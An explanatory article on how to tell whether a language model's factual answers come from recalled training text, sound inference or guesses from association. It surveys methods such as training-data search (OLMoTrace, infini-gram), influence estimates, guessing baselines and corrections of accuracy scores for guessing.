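# Telling knowledge from guesswork in a language model's answers to questions beyond its training data

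## Three ways a model can arrive at a right answer

A large language model asked where the children's author Astrid Lindgren was born will almost certainly answer "Sweden", which is right. The training text may have stated the answer, the model may have put it together from other facts, or it may have guessed from a Swedish-sounding name. It hardly matters which for Lindgren, but it matters a great deal for a person or an event that the training text never covered, because the model can still guess from the name and the guess will read just as well.

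### How a model learns from text

Training consists mostly of one exercise, repeated over an enormous body of text. The program takes a passage, gives a probability to every word that might come next, and compares these probabilities with the word that did come next. It then adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, so that the actual word would get slightly more probability another time. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the quantity that training drives down as the average, over the training texts, of

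−Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the word at position i, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the words before it. With natural logarithms, a word given probability 1/4 adds 1.39 to the sum, and a word given 1/2 adds 0.69.

Nothing in this exercise marks a sentence as true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two kinds of thing a model has to learn. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern and can't be worked out from other text. The model still learns the usual form of sentences about births. In millions of sentences, a place or a date comes after "was born in", so places and dates get most of the probability, whoever the sentence is about. The probabilities always add up to one, even though for an obscure person they may be spread thinly over hundreds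 of towns. The program still picks a town, and the finished sentence doesn't show how low that town's probability was.

Developers give a model further training, in part to teach it to decline questions it cannot answer, but this works imperfectly. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic (2025) examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it declined by default, but that internal signals for familiar names switched this default off. This could happen even when the model recognized a name but had learned little else about it, and the model then made something up. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. According to OpenAI, hallucinations persist partly because most tests reward a lucky guess over an "I don't know".

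The training text also ends at some date, called the training cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists April 30, 2026. Some developers publish two dates. For a Claude model released in November 2025, Anthropic lists training data up to August 2025 but "reliable knowledge" only up to May. One likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for months or years, so a text collection that ends in August contains little about July. The date at which a model's measured knowledge drops is its effective cutoff, which can be well before the official one.

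Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that a model may have no accurate information about events after its training cutoff. Reynolds (2026) explains in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that once training ends, a new fact cannot causally affect the output of a model that works from its training text alone. A search tool lets new facts affect the output, but the answer's accuracy then depends on the page the tool finds.

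### Recall, inference and guesses from association

The Lindgren question can illustrate all three routes. Recall means producing an answer that the training text stated. In this case, the text said that Lindgren was born in Sweden, and the model repeats it. The wording may differ, since a model can store a fact without storing any particular sentence.

Inference means combining things the training text stated to produce an answer it did not state. For example, one page might put Lindgren's birth near Vimmerby and another might describe Vimmerby as a Swedish town, so a model could infer that Lindgren was born in Sweden. Anthropic observed this kind of inference in Claude when it was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internal signals for "Dallas is in Texas" appeared first and then fed into signals for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When the researchers swapped the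 Texas signals for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. The swap should not have had this effect if Claude had merely stored the whole question with its answer.

A guess from association is an answer that a model produces because it often appears with words in the question, whether or not it is true. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024), which is also the source of the Lindgren example, describes several causes of such guesses. The form of a name can lead a model to answer that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea. Phrasing can also produce a guess. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", whatever the name, because "London" so often follows "was born in".

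An association can also attach to one particular person. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, two names that often appear in the same documents. Given "Barack Obama studied in the city of", a model can use this link to answer "Chicago", which the paper counts as true. (Obama is better known for having taught law there, and the example works at least as well with that verb.) Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the same link again gives "Chicago", which is false because Obama was born in Honolulu. The link gives the same answer both times because it doesn't depend on the verb. When Cheang and colleagues sorted hallucinations by cause, they found that the ones based on such links looked much like correct answers inside the model.

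A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training text that predicts answers but has no bearing on the fact in question, such as the correlation between surname and birthplace. It is called a shortcut when a model can use it to answer a question while ignoring part of the question.

More than one of these routes can contribute to the same answer. The training text may have stated where Lindgren was born while her name also made the same word more likely, and there may be no fact about which of the two produced the answer. Saynova and colleagues allow for this by collecting clear cases of each route instead of trying to classify every answer. To study reliance on names, for instance, they made up people, about whom a model cannot have memorised anything.

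### Why accuracy does not separate them

A test that counts right answers gives the same credit however the model arrived at them. Suppose one model recalls the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and declines the rest. If a second model recalls 40, guesses at the other 60 and gets 20 of those guesses right, both models score 60.

How often guesses are right depends heavily on what the test asks. In OpenAI's example, a guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Guessing a country of birth from a distinctive surname works far more often, so a test full of such questions can make a model look well informed about people it has stored nothing about.

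This has misled researchers as well as users. In a well-known set of experiments on where models store facts, researchers used 1,209 sentence completions that GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, had got right, and assumed that all of them were recalled. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these answers, about 42%, were likely to rest on cues such as the form of a name. Another count found 365 answers about subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model had probably not memorised the fact; the two groups may overlap. The accuracy score did not reveal either problem. Both counts are estimates, because a телling surname next to a right answer does not prove that the surname produced it, and Wikipedia page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appeared in training. GPT-2 XL is also tiny by present standards, so the 42% should not be applied to current models.

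Counting wrong answers separately helps a little. The 40 errors from the second model above show that it was guessing, but not which of its right answers were guesses. A change in both counts is also hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones. It must therefore have declined less often, but the extra right answers could have been either stored facts or lucky guesses.

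Errors can also have more than one explanation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cannot name Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and would have produced it if asked "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"

### Two criteria for knowledge

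Most philosophers agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, but they disagree about what it lacks. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Under one definition, a guess is not knowledge because it is not a belief, since a belief must fit with a whole system of other beliefs. Under another, a guess is not knowledge because nothing justifies it. Two simpler criteria are usually enough for judging a model's answers.

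The first criterion is that the answer derives from text that supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* starts from a related analysis, in which knowledge is justified true belief. Here, supporting text takes the place of the justification. Recall of a true statement and sound inference both meet this criterion, but a guess from association does not, even when it is right.

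The second is that the answer would have differed had the fact differed. Robert Nozick proposed this in 1981 as part of a definition of knowledge, which Oxford Bibliographies (2020) gives as follows. A person S knows a statement p exactly when four things hold:

1. the statement is true;
2. S believes it;
3. S would not believe it if it were false;
4. S would believe it if it were true.

Philosophers call the third clause the sensitivity condition. To apply it, one imagines the situation most like the actual one in which p is false, and asks whether S would still believe p using the same method. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a belief that is true by accident fails because the person holds it in a similar situation where it is false. Had Lindgren been born in Norway to the same parents, biographies would have given Norway as the birthplace, and a model that recalls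 them would answer "Norway", while a model that guesses from the name would still answer "Sweden".

(The labels in this literature can confuse. Fierro and colleagues attach Nozick's name to the justified-belief definition, and Reynolds uses Nozick's term "truth-tracking" in a looser sense of his own.)

The two criteria usually agree, but they give different results when a text is right by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells Bertrand Russell's case of a person who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. A model can be in the same position. Suppose the only page that names a town's mayor dates from 2019, and the mayor lost office in 2021 and won it back in 2025. In 2026 the model gives the right name because the page names that person as mayor, but it would have given the same name had the mayor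 lost in 2025. If a page from 2019 does not support a claim about 2026, which is a fair objection, then much of what models recall about office-holders, prices and records fails the first criterion too.

Nozick's condition is harder to apply to scheduled events. In another case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a newspaper in May 2009 that London will host the 2012 Olympics, which supports their belief that it will. If the British economy had later collapsed and the Games had gone elsewhere, the 2009 newspaper would still have carried the same report, so the belief is insensitive by that comparison. But if the closest alternative is one in which Paris won the vote in 2005, the newspaper would have reported that Paris was the host, and the belief is sensitive. We have to decide which alternative is closest before we can tell whether the belief meets the condition.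 The same is true when a model answers from an announcement about an event after its cutoff.

The second criterion doesn't apply to mathematics. 42 × 17 is always 714, so we can't ask what a model would have answered if the product were different. The first criterion still applies, since a model may have calculated the product or guessed it by chance.

The criteria can also disagree in the other direction. A dentist's name might appear on dozens of pages together with Leeds, though no page states or implies where she works. A model asked which city she practises in answers "Leeds" from the association alone. The answer fails the first criterion because no text supports it, but if she had worked in York, her name would have appeared with York and the answer would have changed. The same model may also answer "Leeds" when asked where she was born. If that is correct, it is correct by luck, because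 the association would be the same if she had been born in York and moved to Leeds as a child. One association can therefore be sensitive to one fact about a person but not to another.

Experimenters apply the second criterion by changing the question or the training text, because they can't change history to see what a model would have answered.

### Interpolation

In its everyday sense, "interpolation" means answering a new case by its likeness to cases in the training text. The word covers both reasonable inferences and guesses from association. Suppose the training text includes reports of January snow in two villages of an Alpine valley but nothing about a third village between them. A model that answers "snow" for the third has interpolated, and the answer is a reasonable inference because neighbouring villages share their weather. A model that says a person named Lindgren was born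 in Sweden because other Lindgrens were born there has also interpolated, but its answer is a guess from association.

The difference is whether the similarity bears on the fact, which is a matter of degree. Calderon and colleagues use a single category for facts that a model has apparently not stored but can produce after working through intermediate steps. They list both multi-step reasoning and educated guessing as ways a model can produce these facts. So calling an answer interpolation doesn't specify whether the model inferred it or guessed. Mathematicians also use the word in a stricter geometric sense, for a new point inside the region that the known points enclose.

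### Terms for the measurements

A model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position in the text. A hidden state in a real model has thousands of numbers, but a toy one might be (0.5, −1, 2).

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's hidden states. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds the results. With weights (2, 1, 0.5), the toy state scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so if scores above zero mean "correct", the probe labels this answer correct. Researchers fit the weights using answers they have already marked right or wrong.

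AUROC measures how well a probe or other detector separates positive cases from negative ones. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if a detector of false answers gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two true answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one false and one true answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

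Perplexity measures how little probability a model gave to the words of a text. It is e raised to the average of −log p over the words, where p is the probability the model gave each word, given the words before it. A two-word text whose words got probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had been choosing evenly among four words each time. A much-repeated falsehood can have a lower perplexity than an obscure truth.

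## Checking whether the training text contained the answer

A model can recall an answer only if its training text stated it, so the most direct test is to search that text. If a thorough search finds nothing, the model must have inferred the answer or guessed it. If the search finds the answer, the model may have recalled it, but it may still have guessed.

Most developers keep their training text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. Much of the research below therefore uses OLMo or other small open models, which are far weaker than the leading commercial ones.

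### How OLMoTrace finds matches

The institute's tool OLMoTrace highlights the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool does this for a model trained on 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Reading all of this text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses a prebuilt index called infini-gram.

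The index works like a card file with one card for every position in the training text. Each card shows the text from that position onward, and the cards are in alphabetical order, so all the cards that begin with a given phrase are next to each other. Each step of a lookup halves the part of the file left to search, so searching a trillion cards takes only about 40 steps.

The same lookup finds the longest match when the whole phrase is missing. Suppose an answer contains "built for the 1962 World Fair" but the training text does not. The phrase would belong between two neighbouring cards, which might begin "built for the 1960 Winter Olympics" and "built for the 1964 season". No other card can share more opening words with the phrase, so the longest match starting at "built" is "built for the".

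OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. It does this lookup from every token in the answer and keeps each match that is not part of a longer one. A match may not run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long matches with unusual words.
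3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match.
4. It merges overlapping matches, as well as excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that favours documents sharing words, especially rare ones, with the question and the answer.

For answers of 458 tokens on average, the search took about four and a half seconds.

In one example, a model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace highlighted the whole clause. Next to the answer, it listed documents containing those words, each with some surrounding text and usually a way to reach the original web page. The user can then check whether a page states the claim as fact or, for instance, quotes it as a mistake. The ranking is only a rough guide. Another model, GPT-4o, rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

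Most matches are much less informative than this one. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt the matching procedure as open software and applied it to three models, including OLMo 3. When the models continued ordinary sentences, the longest match averaged only 13 to 18 tokens. Most outputs that matched in full were short, such as "Thank you!". A match is useful evidence of recall only if it connects the subject of the question to the answer. If the model answers only "1962", one has to search for several wordings of a sentence that connects that year to the Space Needle.

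### When the training text is secret

One substitute for a secret training collection is a public one that resembles it. RedPajama, for example, is a 1.3-trillion-token imitation of the training text of Meta's first LLaMA model. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) extends exact search to collections on the scale of the Internet. But a public collection may lack licensed books or other private material that the model trained on, so the search misses the source. It may also include pages that the developer filtered out, so the search finds a source that wasn't in the training text. *Infini-gram mini* also warns that some documents match a question superficially but are unrelated to it.

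An ordinary web search is easier but less reliable. Liu, Blanton and colleagues point out that search engines may drop results for efficiency or profit. Results also change over time, and only pages written before the training cutoff can explain the model's answer. Pages from well before it are preferable, since the effective cutoff may be earlier.

A tester can also check whether the model trained on a particular page. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's outputs. The tester gives the model the beginning of the page, asks for several continuations and measures how closely they resemble the real one. A close resemblance suggests that the page was in the training text, but a weak resemblance is little evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn a fact from a page without learning its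 wording.

Another option is to count co-occurrences, the documents that contain both the subject and the answer. This finds a fact in any wording, as long as the names stay the same. But a document can contain both names without stating the fact, as many documents about Barack Obama and Chicago do. A count of zero is therefore more informative than a high count, and researchers use low counts to select two-step questions whose answers probably appear nowhere in the training text. Even a zero can be wrong, as Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) found in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*. Infini-gram's approximate counts sometimes missed rare pairs, so they used a different tool for those.

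How often words occur is also a weak guide to whether an answer is true. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested this with two small models trained on RedPajama itself, so they had no need of a substitute. On general-knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's phrases separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The model's own probabilities did better. Very frequent answers were often false, which the researchers attribute to stock phrases. Adding the counts to the probabilities raised one classifier's accuracy from 59% to 73% on one set of questions, but only from 77% to 78% on another. (Guessing would score 50%.)

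### How closely answers follow the corpus

Researchers can also use counts to check how closely a model's probabilities follow the statistics of its training text in general. They compare the model with an n-gram model, which predicts text purely by counting. If "the capital of" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and "France" comes next 50 times, an n-gram model gives "France" a probability of 0.05. The infini-gram version bases each count on the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the corpus.

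Wang and colleagues call the agreement between the two models distributional memorization. They define it as

ρ(log P_corpus, log P_model)

where the two lists contain the probabilities that the counting model and the language model give to the correct answers in a test, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both models put the answers in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the counting model gives four answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.01, and the language model gives them 0.70, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.02. Only the middle two have changed places, and the correlation is 0.8.

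The main counting model in this work uses pairs of phrases, one from the question and one from the answer. It divides the number of documents that contain both phrases by the number of times the question's phrase occurs. Because it counts pairs across whole documents, it can detect links between words that are far apart.

The researchers tested the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. The correlation was strongest on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 for phrases of three tokens. It was weaker on MMLU, a broad exam that mixes knowledge with reasoning, and fell as the models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics problems. The models did translate better from languages with more matching phrase pairs in the corpus, so relevant text helped them even though their probabilities did not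 follow how often phrases appeared in it.

Agreement with the corpus also doesn't always grow with accuracy. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used the infini-gram version of the measure to track the Pythia models through training. The correlation on TriviaQA rose and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy kept improving. About 89% of the token sequences that the infini-gram model matched had five or fewer tokens, so this version mostly measures agreement on short phrases.

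Distributional memorization is measured over a whole set of questions, so it can't classify a single answer. A high correlation could also come from either recall or guesses based on association, because the count includes both phrase pairs that state a fact and pairs that merely appear near each other.

### Which documents affect an answer

Influence studies estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The ideal experiment would remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changed. Since this would cost too much for millions of documents, researchers approximate the effect with calculus. If f is the log-probability of the answer, the estimated influence of a document x is

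−∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's prediction error on the document, and ∇L(x) describes how this error changes with each parameter. Multiplying by −H⁻¹, which accounts for how the parameters interact, gives an estimate of how the document moved the parameters in training. Multiplying this estimate by ∇f gives the estimated change in the answer's log-probability. A score of 1 means the document multiplied the answer's probability by about 2.7.

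Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked 5 million documents in this way for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

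For the smaller model, the researchers found the answer for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found it for 30% and none. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains the 30%. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show a procedure. For questions about the slope of a line, these documents included JavaScript code that calculated a slope and textbook exercises with the formula. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on separate documents.

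The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so they may not have included rare documents that stated the mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in sampled documents that had little influence. This supports the view that the models inferred the results, at least for simple calculations.

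### Comparing facts the model saw with facts it did not

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how OLMo 2 models answer four-option multiple-choice questions with and without a source in their training text. They wrote some questions from documents in the training text and others about events after March 25, 2025, by which time all of these models had been released. For their main results, they removed any question about later events that any of the models had answered correctly even once in an open-ended format. This reduced contamination, but it also favored questions that were hard for the models. The table shows accuracy with and without this filter.

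| Questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic text seen in training | 75.5% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| Web text seen in training | 70.1% | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| Later news quizzes, filtered | 33.9% | 38.2% | 43.6% |
| Later news quizzes, unfiltered | 24.6% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| Later events from Wikipedia, filtered | 32.9% | 36.4% | 43.8% |
| Later events from Wikipedia, unfiltered | 47.5% | 52.6% | 60.5% |

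In every comparison, the models did better on what they had seen. But the largest model answered 60.5% of the unfiltered Wikipedia questions correctly, when random choice would give 25%. It cannot have recalled reports of the events, because they happened after its training data was collected. It may have used older background knowledge or ruled out implausible options.

Having seen the problem mattered much less for school mathematics. The largest model solved 90.1% of problems from a set it had trained on and 87.6% of unseen problems from the same source. This agrees with Ruis and colleagues' finding about procedures, although LUMOS compares scores and does not estimate the influence of any document.

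Ye and colleagues also compared frequently mentioned subjects with subjects named exactly once in the training text. The largest model correctly answered 92.2% of questions about the frequent subjects and 68.2% of questions about those named once. Some questions in the second group may have been guessable. One sample question in the study's prompts is about the style of a church in Nainital, India, and the options are "Gothic", "Modern", "Baroque" and "Renaissance". Someone who had never heard of the church might well choose the correct answer, "Gothic".

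The smallest model answered 53.6% of the questions about subjects mentioned once, but a linear probe gave the correct answers an average score of 84.3%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had stored many facts it failed to produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because that average covers only correct answers, so a probe that rated every answer highly would do just as well.

The models' judgments of their own answers were also more accurate on material they had seen. The largest model's judgments were correct 80% to 84% of the time on seen material, but only 53% to 55% of the time on the filtered questions about later events. Without the filter, they were correct 64% to 67% of the time on later events, so part of the drop came from the choice of questions.

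### Sources that a search misses

Exact search can miss a source that states the answer in other words. Searching for "Lindgren was born in Vimmerby" won't find "Vimmerby, the author's birthplace". The source may also be in another language. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to their English questions in influential documents in Spanish or Portuguese.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much an exact search can overlook. They trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. The training text still contained near-copies or shorter fragments of some of these passages,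 and others followed a simple pattern, such as counting, that the model could continue without any copy. When the researchers also deleted looser matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

Searches that allow inexact matches find some text that exact search misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that tolerates changed, added and missing words. It lists 36 test questions for which only this soft search flagged a possible copy in a training corpus, and manual checks confirmed that several had reworded equivalents there. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares meanings. Its method turns each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and a language model then judges the closest pairs. But text with similar content may not include the answer. For one set of logic puzzles, most of the close matches that weren't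 exact copies were much easier puzzles. The method also takes a lot of computation, so the researchers searched only a 1% sample of OLMo 3's main training text, which would have a 1-in-100 chance of including a page that occurs once.

### Sources that played no part

A search can also find a document that states the answer but had little effect on the model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace's results do not show what caused an answer or what supports it. In one of their examples, the tool traces a calculation step with the result 210 to a document containing the same step. The match does not show whether the model copied the step or worked it out itself.

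Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared documents that state a fact with documents that affect a model's answer. They searched all 365 million passages of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text for 5,415 facts. BM25 placed a passage stating the fact among its first ten results for 84.5% of the facts. TrackStar, an influence method the researchers developed, did so for only 51.5%. They then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's.

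Many of the influential passages supported a guess from association. The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model guesses from links between names and nationalities. If a search of the training text had found an obituary of Shumye, the answer would have looked like recall.

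A document that taught the model a fact early in training may have little measurable effect at the end, so a low influence score does not prove that the document was irrelevant. Influential passages stated the fact more often when the model was larger or further along in training, so the mismatch between passages that influence a model and passages that state the fact may be smaller in today's much larger models.

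Removing the document and retraining the model would be a better check, but it is far too expensive for a large model, and other copies of the fact might remain. Finding out how easy the answer was to guess takes much less work. An obituary in the training text is better evidence of recall if Shumye died in Oslo than if he died in Addis Ababa, because his name would not have suggested Oslo.

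## Measuring how well a guess from association would score

Testers can measure how easy a set of questions is to guess by withholding information needed to know the answers, such as the names of the people asked about, and calculating the share of questions the model still gets right. This share is the guessing baseline. An accuracy of 70% is impressive if the baseline is 5%, but not if it is 65%.

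The options in a multiple-choice test can reveal the answer, so a model may guess better than the 25% expected from random choice among four options. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) treats it as a warning sign if a model beats random choice when it sees only the options. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) adds a control that pairs each question with the options of a different question. A model that relies on the question should then score at chance.

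### Building a baseline for open questions

Open questions have no options to choose from, so the tester has to remove or replace part of the question.

One way to measure how well a guess from association would score is to hide the subject of the question. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. They compared its answers to sentences like "Steve Jobs was born in ___" with its answers when the name was also blank. For more than half of the 41 kinds of fact, the two sets of answers had similar distributions, with a correlation above 0.6. BERT named the right answer 30.36% of the time on a standard test in which a few answers were very common. It scored 16.47% on a new test in which each answer to a given kind of question was equally common. The five most common correct answers of each kind covered about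 8% of the questions in the new test, but the five answers BERT gave most often still made up 52% of its answers.

A prompt that asks about the wrong fact can score higher than one that asks about the right fact. When Cao and colleagues tested BERT on where people had worked, it gave the right place 11% of the time for "X used to work in Y" and 40% of the time for "X was born in Y". The places BERT tends to name after "was born in" happened to match the test's answers better.

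The baseline for guessing has to be measured on the same version of the model that takes the test. Yang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *UniArk* that a model got 5.23% of answers right with the subject hidden. Further training on questions of the same kind raised this to between 12.77% and 15.91%, depending on the training method. Part of the improvement from such training can therefore come from better guessing.

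A tester can instead keep the subject and hide the relation, meaning what the question asks about the subject. Asking for "a city connected with Barack Obama" shows how often the association with Chicago would supply the answer to a more specific question. (Two-step questions allow similar shortcuts.)

Swapping the name in a question for another of the same type shows how much the answer depends on the individual. If a question about where Astrid Lindgren was born becomes one about the film director Ingmar Bergman, the right country is still Sweden, but the right town changes from Vimmerby to Uppsala. So a guess based on the type of name would do well on countries and badly on towns.

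The fourth way is to put an invented name into the same sentence. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, paired real and invented questions this way to study when models decline to answer, changing "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" to "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" A tester can use the same pairs to get a guessing baseline by counting how often the model's answer about the invented subject matches the correct answer about the real one. If a model names Jane Austen both times, the words "Who wrote the novel" may be enough to produce her name.

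The choice of invented name depends on which cue the tester wants to measure. *MemoReason* (2026) bans real first names, surnames and place names, as well as slight alterations of them, so that the invented names don't hint at a country. A tester can use such names to measure how well a model guesses from the rest of the sentence. To measure how much a Swedish surname helps the model guess, the tester needs an invented person with a Swedish surname.

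A model can give consistent answers about people who don't exist. Saynova and colleagues invented people with recognisable names and, from GPT-2 XL alone, collected 8,352 completions that fitted a single cue, such as the form of the name or a word shared by the name and the answer. The model ranked each of these completions among its top three for at least five phrasings.

Invented names can also set the baseline too low, because models may decline to answer about a name they don't recognise. Requiring a best guess in both versions of the question helps. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave similarly with nonexistent concepts and rare real ones, which makes invented names a better stand-in for obscure subjects than for famous ones.

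### Correcting a score for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at the rest, and that its guesses are right at a rate g. Its accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k)g

which gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

If accuracy is 0.70 and the guessing rate is 0.40, k is 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. Out of 100 questions, the model knew 50 and guessed at 50, and 20 of the guesses were right. The formula can't identify which 20 of the 70 right answers were guesses.

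*None of the Others* (2025) uses the same correction under the name Cohen's kappa, with g set to one divided by the number of options. On a four-option test, this would put k at 0.60 in the example above, because it counts successful guesses from cues as knowledge. The error can be large. The largest OLMo 2 model scored 60.5% on Ye and colleagues' unfiltered Wikipedia questions about later events, which gives a k of 0.47 when g is 0.25. Some of those answers may have been sound inferences, which k should include, but random choice is too low a baseline to separate them from guesses.

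A k of zero means the model did no better than the baseline, and a negative k means it did worse. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which applies the correction to whether models agree with their own answers, interprets negative values as systematic disagreement. On a factual test, k could be negative if the questions had tempting wrong answers, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 0.70 has a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points. Dividing by 0.60 widens the margin to 15 points for k, even if g is known exactly.

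### When one guessing rate is not enough

The formula assumes that questions whose answers a model doesn't know are as easy to guess as the rest. Suppose half of a test's questions ask for the birth countries of people with distinctive names, where guesses are right 80% of the time, and half ask for birthdays, where guesses are almost never right. Guesses would then be right about 40% of the time across the whole test.

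A model that knows all the countries and no birthdays scores 0.50, and the formula gives a k of 0.17. One that knows all the birthdays and no countries scores 0.90, for a k of 0.83. Each model knows half the answers, and applying the formula to countries and birthdays separately, then averaging, gives the correct k of 0.50 for both.

Models also guess more readily at some kinds of fact than at others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about 3,000 invented subjects and found that the rate of made-up answers depended on the relation being asked about. To check that the names weren't responsible, the researchers had another model rate how real, fictional or nonsensical each name looked. The link between relation and hallucination remained after they controlled for these ratings. These differences also affect g, because a model that declines to answer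 can't get lucky answers.

A model with enough partial knowledge to rule out two of four options will guess correctly half the time. With g at 0.25, the formula then gives a k of one third, even if the model knows none of the answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), which divides right answers into known ones and lucky guesses in the same way, notes that partial knowledge makes the true share of known answers lower than the formula suggests.

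### How associations compete with facts

Models learn to associate names that often appear together because this alone helps them predict the next word. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu attribute models' difficulty in learning new facts from a few texts to a bias towards learning which words occur together.

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) investigated how often such associations displace the right answer. In their hypothetical example, Canada appears with Toronto in 246 documents and with Ottawa in 19, so a model that relied on these counts would name Toronto as the capital. They tested several models, including GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They also counted how many documents mentioned each subject together with each possible answer.

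A rule that always chose the answer with the highest count got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did. The rule ignored the relation when counting, but its task was easier because it chose only from the correct answers to questions of the same kind. For a question about a capital, the candidates included no rivers or people.

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right one did. For instance, the model said that Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo (43 documents) instead of Kyoto (14), and that Bell Labs was owned by Google instead of Nokia. The figure rose to 95% for facts whose right answer hardly ever appeared with the subject, but almost any wrong answer would have had a higher count in those cases. In the other 62% of errors, the wrong answer did not have the higher count, so something else must have contributed.

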